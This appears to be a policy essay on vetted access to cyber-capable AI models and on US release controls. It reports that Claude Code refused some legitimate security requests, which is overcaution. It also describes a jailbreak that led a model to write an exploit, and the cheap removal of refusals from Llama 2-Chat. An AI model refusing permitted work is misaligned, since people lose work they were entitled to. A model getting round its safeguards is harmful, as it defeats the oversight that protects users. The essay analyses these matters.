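| Work it allows | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with permission, to test them | Such tests on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
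| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. Defense Access requires little else.

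Red Team Access requires more evidence. A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue, a public record of known security flaws. A firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A team that tests its own company's systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

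Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls, though an attestation is only the applicant's own word. Red teams, for example, need background checks and phishing-resistant logins. These controls guard against theft, as do the European Union's storage checks for explosives precursors.

Anthropic records what approved users do to look for misuse. By default, its staff review activity that automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt, and a planned system will let others store the data themselves. The programme's help page gives no retention period.

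A refused applicant can apply again after seven days but has no independent body to appeal to. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page lists possible reasons for refusal, including doubts about an organisation's identity, a risk that its government could compel it to hand over access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof, and it now runs the scheme as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research on security flaws. Customers without approval can use the models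 to review and repair code and to think through possible threats.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check includes government ID. Since 1 October they have also needed a physical security key to log in. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last factor has no fixed threshold, so the scheme resembles a may-issue licence.

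On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as everybody else, and only organisations approved for Red get fewer refusals. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still gain nothing on those models. Anthropic treats individuals better here, because Defense Access includes its Mythos models.

OpenAI offers little help to individuals it refuses. Some can try the identity check again, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company also removed some people's access to Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Approved customers must arrange any exemption from data retention separately.

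In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports passing OpenAI's identity check but still receiving a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a bug, but an appeal could correct that kind of mistake.

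### Exemptions for biologists

Approval for security work doesn't extend to biology. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It introduced them as a precaution against models that could, in Anthropic's words, "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using such weapons.

Anthropic exempts some users from its restrictions after vetting them by hand. It checks whether their organisation is legitimate and complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects information. OpenAI described a similar exemption in 2025 for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. Both descriptions are much less detailed than the rules for cybersecurity. A vaccine researcher can't tell from Anthropic's short account which documents would be enough, how long a decision takes, or what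 to do after a refusal.

### What applicants actually prove

| Scheme | Identity | Purpose | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations Anthropic selected | Securing important software | An attack on them could be catastrophic |
| Defense Access | Photo ID or business details | Applicant's own description | Little beyond attested security controls |
| Red Team Access | Business details | Authorised testing | Accreditation, certificates or past work |
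| Specialized Access | Business details | Authority to test critical systems, and work the lower tier doesn't allow | In-depth review with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Government ID and a physical key | Intended defensive use | Ability to strengthen cybersecurity |
| Daybreak Red | Checks on the organisation | Intended defensive use | Security capabilities |
| Anthropic's biology exemption | Part of the manual vetting | Compliance with policies | Legitimacy and information security |

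Identity is the easiest of these to establish. Purpose is the hardest, since in the lower tiers the main evidence is what applicants write about themselves. A system owner's permission is better evidence, because it comes from the person who would suffer from an attack. An accreditation or a year of trading is hard to fake, but it shows competence and reputation, which the scientist accused of the anthrax attacks also had. It also favours established firms. A six-month-old company with excellent testers but no accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE credit would have to wait. (FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks.)

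Malice is so rare, and experts predict it so poorly, that none of this evidence can reliably show what an approved user will do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for organisations, says that its checks will not prevent all misuse. The retained records are therefore probably at least as important as the application form. They are more powerful than Mill's poison register, because a chemist sees only the sale, while an AI company can see what customers do with the model and stop them. But this means the company is reading, or could read, its customers' most sensitive work.

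Anthropic also has a method that depends less on judging people. Since August, some business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't give the model their own instructions. The company argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a malicious user can't steer the model towards an attack. Customers have much less to prove about themselves, although Anthropic has to show that the product is safe. The scans can't replace direct access for people whose work is open-ended, such as someone investigating an unfamiliar break-in.

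### How much harmless work gets blocked?

Neither company has published the share of harmless requests its safeguards block, which is the figure that would matter most to honest users. The published tests don't measure this. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports results from CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. The generally available model's safeguards blocked every trial at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 trials. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as without safeguards.

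So the tiers differ as intended. The result also means that, for attacks like these, the only safeguards against a malicious Red Team user exploiting the model's full ability are vetting, monitoring and the threat of removal. Anthropic still blocks some actions for that tier, such as deploying ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

OpenAI found a similar gap in its own evaluation. The restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests and the standard model completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. This measures how much approval helps a specialist, but not how often a programmer with an innocent question gets a refusal.

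Individual complaints show that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes refuses legitimate requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security researcher describes being refused after asking it about new configuration options in Git, the software programmers use to track changes to code. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, the writer describes asking for help examining a worm that was attacking Claude Code users. The tool refused that too and linked to the verification programme. Both incidents happened in the spring. Two anecdotes can't show how common such false positives are, but Anthropic says it is trying to reduce them.

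There are also no published figures for actual waiting times, approvals, refusals or abandoned applications. Anthropic's two-day and two-week figures are targets, and it admits missing the two-week one. In Los Angeles, the equivalent figures for gun permits showed a problem that was not apparent from the written rules.

It is also unclear how many foreign and independent researchers lack access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, but OpenAI offered access to Ukraine's government in September for defending civilian infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined Glasswing. A lone researcher in an excluded country may be just as honest as these governments and large institutions but has nobody to negotiate for them.

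### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Restricted access was supposed to give defenders a head start, and they have found many flaws. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical severity. Only some partners answered the survey behind the partners' total, so Anthropic thinks it is far too low. But fewer than half of those who answered disclosed how many flaws they had fixed.

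Anthropic's public ledger covers a different set of flaws, and its record of repairs is discouraging. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger's entries as of 2 November.

| Flaws in Anthropic's ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Total findings reported | 37,966 |
| Listed individually | 7,349 |
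| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the valid, individually listed flaws were marked fixed (217 of 5,276). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes. These figures don't look like a success, even though the ledger probably understates repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic's work, and Glasswing's partners may fix their own products without announcing it.

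The main problem is a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws the models find. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and launched a free scanner whose results maintainers check themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

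A head start does little good if defenders can't use it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. Giving more defenders access to models that find flaws won't help much unless more people also repair those flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to pay for some of this access and repair work. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

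These figures don't show whether vetting has stopped any attackers. VulnCheck found that criminals had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, which is weak evidence for the scheme because most flaws aren't worth an attacker's time. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general.

### Who should choose the users?

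Supporters of the *Good-Faith Actor Principle* think developers should put models for trusted users ahead of models for everyone if they have to choose. Under the principle, a powerful technology only has to be safe when used by people who set out to do good, not by people who set out to do harm. Supporters argue that society can get faster research and cheaper manufacturing without giving everyone the strongest models, and that making a model safe for every possible user may make it less inventive and more brittle. They also argue that societies already apply this principle to nuclear and biological technology.

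The refusals described above lend this principle some support, because a model that must be safe even when criminals use it is less useful to the people who fight them. One objection is that progress depends on the ingenuity of millions of people. The principle's proposer replies that access can be both restricted and broad. That may be true for large companies, but current schemes are narrowest for independent researchers, who often have the unusual ideas. The principle also assumes that gatekeepers can recognise good faith. If they mostly go by accreditation, it will favour respectable organisations, whatever their intentions.

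Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, based on the model as well as the user. Models for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could use them anonymously or download them. Models for exploration, meaning research and development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as abilities increase. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and their use would be fully recorded.

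A model would be rated on its capability, its autonomy, the damage possible in the field where people use it, and its declared use, and the highest rating would set its tier. Calling a powerful model educational would therefore not lower its tier. Access within each tier would be restricted by default. Until its developer demonstrated its safety, a model would get the narrowest access its tier allowed or move up a tier.

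The proposal sensibly separates what a model can do from who may use it, but its boundaries could restrict access drastically. Models that work for long periods with authority to act on a user's behalf would move towards the top tier even if their other abilities were modest. Ordinary customers already use programming agents that nearly fit this description. Toh and Jain do not estimate how many people would lose access or how much harm the change would prevent.

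They would also rather have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers and set the conditions of access than leave this to developers. They reason that developers who classify their own models act quickly, but nobody verifies the result.

One objection to private gatekeepers is that they have interests of their own. Unlike a licensing official, an AI company earns money from the customers it approves. This makes it less likely to refuse everybody out of caution, but it might also make it too lenient with a large customer. OpenAI says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. A company may also compete with applicants. Anthropic sells a tool that scans code for flaws, and another firm that wants to build a security product with the programme's models must first describe that product to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has abused this position,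 but an outsider would find it hard to tell if it had.

American constitutional safeguards such as those in *Freedman* bind governments, not companies, so a company can refuse someone access without proving anything to a court. A customer can go to a rival, as the researcher whom OpenAI turned away had already done. That works only while companies apply different rules. If they all adopted the same list of trusted users, one mistake could exclude someone from all of them.

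Identity checks also create a privacy risk, which an independent gatekeeper would not remove. A company that holds both a researcher's passport details and their requests has a record of who is investigating what. If that record leaked or a court ordered its release, someone studying spyware used by their own government could be in danger. Such records have leaked before, as with California's gun-permit data. Tools that return only repairs could let some researchers stay anonymous, because they give users less to misuse. But so far Anthropic offers Mythos scans to organisations on its Enterprise plan, which are the customers least likely to need anonymity.

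## Must AI developers get permission before they release a model?

Anthropic and OpenAI vet security researchers, and in 2026 the US government began to act as a gatekeeper to the companies themselves. No federal statute required a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but in June officials forced one company to take its newest models offline and persuaded another to hold back its own.

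### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cybersecurity abilities. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

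All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Tech Policy Press, a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The final order is weaker than even the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA object to a new medicine. If the NSA spends 30 days with a model and concludes that it is dangerous, or can't tell, the developer may still release it.

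The law firm Fenwick points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because a wider release usually comes after the trusted partners get access. An analysis on Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing those partners. The NSA's test covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

### The June letter

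On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report relayed in *Suspending Fable 5 access*.

Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. According to Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with officials, but raised concerns about advanced models in general.

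On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, even one of its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, late that evening.

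News reports differ on how much Lutnick explained. A Reuters report in Dawn said officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) said Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports are right if he named the danger without giving evidence of it. The government had not published the letter when the legal site Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

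The letter immediately reversed the default. Anthropic now had to satisfy the Commerce Department under a standard nobody had publicly stated. On 26 June the Department let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his officials' evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks.

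Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to let government partners test its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) interpreted the early testing as a way to avoid another delay.

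Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If officials accepted such a scale, there would at least be a standard for judging the next dispute.

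### Was the shutdown worthwhile?

Officials had a reasonable case for acting before they knew more. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable is the same model with more safeguards. When Amazon got past some of those safeguards within days of the launch, nobody could be sure how much further the next person would get. The government could end a shutdown at any time, but it couldn't undo an attack by a foreign intelligence service. This is the argument from option value, and in this case waiting did bring more information.

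Most of that information favoured Anthropic. The company found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also argued that the risks already existed elsewhere. In the break-even rule, *d* was close to 1 for this technique, so blocking it prevented very little. But the new classifier flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

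Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The result also concerns a single jailbreak and doesn't show that other models could do everything Mythos can. Anthropic maintains that they can't. A short shutdown was therefore defensible as a precaution, but hard to justify after those tests, unless officials knew something they have not disclosed.

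### Voluntary, after a warning

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to open access as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

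In early August, officials reportedly finalised the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says they had still not published it by 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standard for new models, decides who gets them early and chooses when the public may have them, all without a statute. The government has published no rules, and he wants courts to be able to review any restriction. He warns that the government could use such a system to give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election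 and refuse it to the Democrats, or to delay a model whose maker competes with a company in which the president's family has invested.

Conner offers these as possibilities, with no evidence that either has happened. But the administration had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court over it. Without published reasons, an outsider can't easily tell whether the June letter was a precaution or a punishment.

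Developers can feel compelled to wait for a review even when it is legally voluntary. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting for officials would cost a developer $50 million and a sudden shutdown after release would cost it $500 million. The developer should wait if it thinks releasing without approval carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. One well-publicised shutdown might convince other companies that the chance is above their own threshold. The evidence that OpenAI waited for this reason is mostly the timing, since the government's request to OpenAI came two weeks after Anthropic's letter. A company that sells to the government also has other reasons to agree.

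Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he would have Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's stated position is similar. Two days before the letter, it called on Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). After the letter, it said that such a power should be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

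As of December 2026, no general federal rule requires developers to get permission before they release a model in the United States. California and New York require them to publish safety frameworks and information about their tests, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but these rules don't require approval. The June licence requirement for Fable and Mythos is gone, but the Commerce Department still has the export-control powers it used that month.

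### What the government would have to prove

Congress has several proposals to replace this arrangement. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

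The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, could not develop or release such a model until it had filed a statement naming its owners and a contact. This is closer to Mill's poison register than to a licence, because no official decides whether the statement is good enough. The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent, government-licensed verifier to report on their safety measures at least every six months. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares startups.

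Under the bill, a developer doesn't have to wait for approval, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the bill lists, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

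The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A federal court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. This test is deferential, so a judge may leave an order in place even if they would have decided differently.

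This puts the burden of proof on the government, but the government also decides whether it has met that burden. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, and courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Fable's whole shutdown lasted less than 45 days, so if it happened again under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic might never get its case before a judge. Anthropic would still get a written explanation and a list of conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would hear about the order within three days.

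The bill is also meant to prevent another June letter. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could argue that this limit doesn't apply to restrictions made for other reasons, such as use by foreign military intelligence, which is roughly the reason Lutnick gave.

Stamos's argument would also have mixed success. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, though it doesn't count another AI model as a source. But the bill describes dangerous help with weapons as "assistance that is not publicly available", so a developer could still argue that this doesn't cover help anyone can get from a rival's model.

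### A judge before the shutdown, or after?

Anthropic's own draft bill would make a court decide first. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company circulated it to a few congressional offices. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case against the model. The judge would decide without deferring to the Department or to the independent evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

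Three Senate negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a third approach, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Newsquawk (2026) relays a Punchbowl report that they were close to a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

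| | What is at issue | Who has to prove it | Who decides | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Whether a model is a covered frontier model | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary | The NSA's director | The developer may release it |
| June export controls | Whether the models still posed too great a risk | In practice, Anthropic | The Commerce Department | The models stay offline |
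| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary, then a deferential court | The model should return, but perhaps only after 45 days |
| Senate draft | Whether a model is unsafe | Not settled | The government, then a court if the company sues | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department | A court that doesn't defer | The model stays available |

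Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge must consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. However, Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

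Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power when they need it, and compared the process to urgent court orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in full in a critical commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and answers that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI may be permanent. Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also notes that an evaluator picked by the company may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

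Mowshowitz has the better argument about speed. A wrongful two-week shutdown is expensive but temporary, and a judge who is new to the subject may need that long to understand the evidence. But a government that can shut down a model without a judge can also threaten to, and a threat leaves no order for a court to review. A sensible compromise would allow an immediate suspension that lapses after a few days unless a court extends it. *Freedman* required something similar of film censors. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft does quite this.

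All this may matter less than how lawmakers define the risk. Both texts require proof of a risk, not proof that the harm will happen, so a judge could block a model if convinced that it creates a 5% chance of an epidemic. Proving that the danger is "imminent" is harder. If a model might help someone build a weapon over the next two years, its developer could say that nothing is imminent, and by the time the danger was imminent, many people might already have what they needed to build one.

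Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls. The government could therefore avoid the demanding court procedure by sending another letter, so the draft would protect Anthropic less than its critics suggest. The FRONTIER Act at least tries to stop the government from doing this.

Both would override many state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on those grounds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to revise this part, which Cimino called "not precise enough". The Cato Institute thinks a single national law is essential. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), which responds to a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing.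 Uniform rules would be simpler for developers, but if Congress got the standard wrong, no state could try a better one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All these powers depend on someone being able to switch the model off, which nobody can do once its developer has published the weights. Users can also strip out the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat using one graphics processor and less than $200.

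An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with it, and would cover modified versions of the model. It would do little about someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, especially in another country. So the government would have to act before the weights are released. But the bill only requires developers to publish a report on the model's risks by the time they release it. Releasing the weights of a model already on the market counts as a substantial change, so the developer would have to publish a new report, but could release the weights without waiting for anyone to review it.

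Supporters of open weights think the benefits outweigh this drawback. In 2025 Ben Brooks, formerly head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, argued for a permissive default in the magazine *AI Frontiers*. He said that speculative risks should not keep the most capable models behind paywalls, because everyone else would then depend on a few companies. With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending its patients' records to anyone, and a researcher can examine it without the developer's approval.

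Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, gave a more political argument in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He thinks nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, because what it does depends on who uses it. A regulator who demanded a guarantee would end up letting only a few organisations have the full model. If AI proved as powerful as the regulator feared, those organisations would have enormous power over everyone else. Howard would regulate harmful uses instead of the development of models.

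The events of June give his argument some support, since one official was able to decide which institutions could use the world's strongest model. But the argument works better for some abilities than for others. Power is more evenly spread if everyone can use AI to write contracts or find flaws in their own software, but that balance doesn't protect anybody if everyone can also use it to design a pathogen, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to, since the largest models need expensive hardware.

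A narrower test is how much a release would add to what people can already do. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, considered this in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to restrict them later. The test is fair to any single developer, but it can fail over a series of releases. If each new model is only 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, no single release looks important, but 15 releases roughly double the help available to the attacker (1.05¹⁵ = 2.08).

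### Release in stages

Developers can also publish weights gradually. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but it didn't stop others from getting the full model's abilities, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of it in August.

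Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them. Its researchers retrained the larger model to help with biology and hacking. Even then it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk, and it added little to what other open models could do. This is the right sort of test because it estimates what a malicious user could do after the developer has lost control of the model. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and better retraining methods may appear after the weights are released.

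Toh and Jain's tiers would make such limits part of the rules by letting people download only the weaker models. This would protect most ordinary uses of open weights, but it wouldn't satisfy Howard, because a few companies would still own the models that matter most for power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, considers even the strictest tier much too permissive. It expects that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and whatever they intended. If so, checking users is pointless, and so is waiting until release, because a model could be dangerous during training. MIRI's researchers drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and monitor those above 10²².

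Under this plan no company would have the strongest models, which partly answers Howard. But somebody would have to monitor large collections of AI chips worldwide, which would give them considerable power too. MIRI's proposal makes sense if its forecast is even moderately likely to be right, for the reasons in the ruin argument. If the forecast is badly wrong, the world would give up many medical and scientific advances for nothing. Experts disagree so widely about the probability that neither side can meet a high standard of proof, so whichever policy is the default will stand.

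### A few months' delay

Restricting access to the leading models works only until someone publishes an equally capable one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap varies, and a model that matches the leaders on general tests may still be worse at a specialised task such as finding software flaws. Anthropic's own estimate of 6 to 12 months for models like Mythos suggests that the gap is longer for that task.

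The value of that time depends on how fast people can prepare. Suppose defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws in important software each month. They would have fixed 27% of them after three months and 72% after a year. If they fixed only 1% a month, they would have fixed about 11% after a year. The slow repairs in Anthropic's public ledger are therefore a bigger problem for restricted access than they may seem.

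A US law could delay American open models for longer, but the best open models are now Chinese. If the law made only American developers wait, attackers would use a Chinese model, and so would hospitals and small companies that wanted to run their own model. American restrictions might still slow Chinese developers a little, because it is easier to build a model when you can study a better one or train on its answers.

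A rule that delayed open weights until defenders had used the same abilities for several months could help with software flaws, even if it bound only the leading companies. But defences against a new pathogen could take years. A restriction lasting that long would have to include China, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft could achieve.
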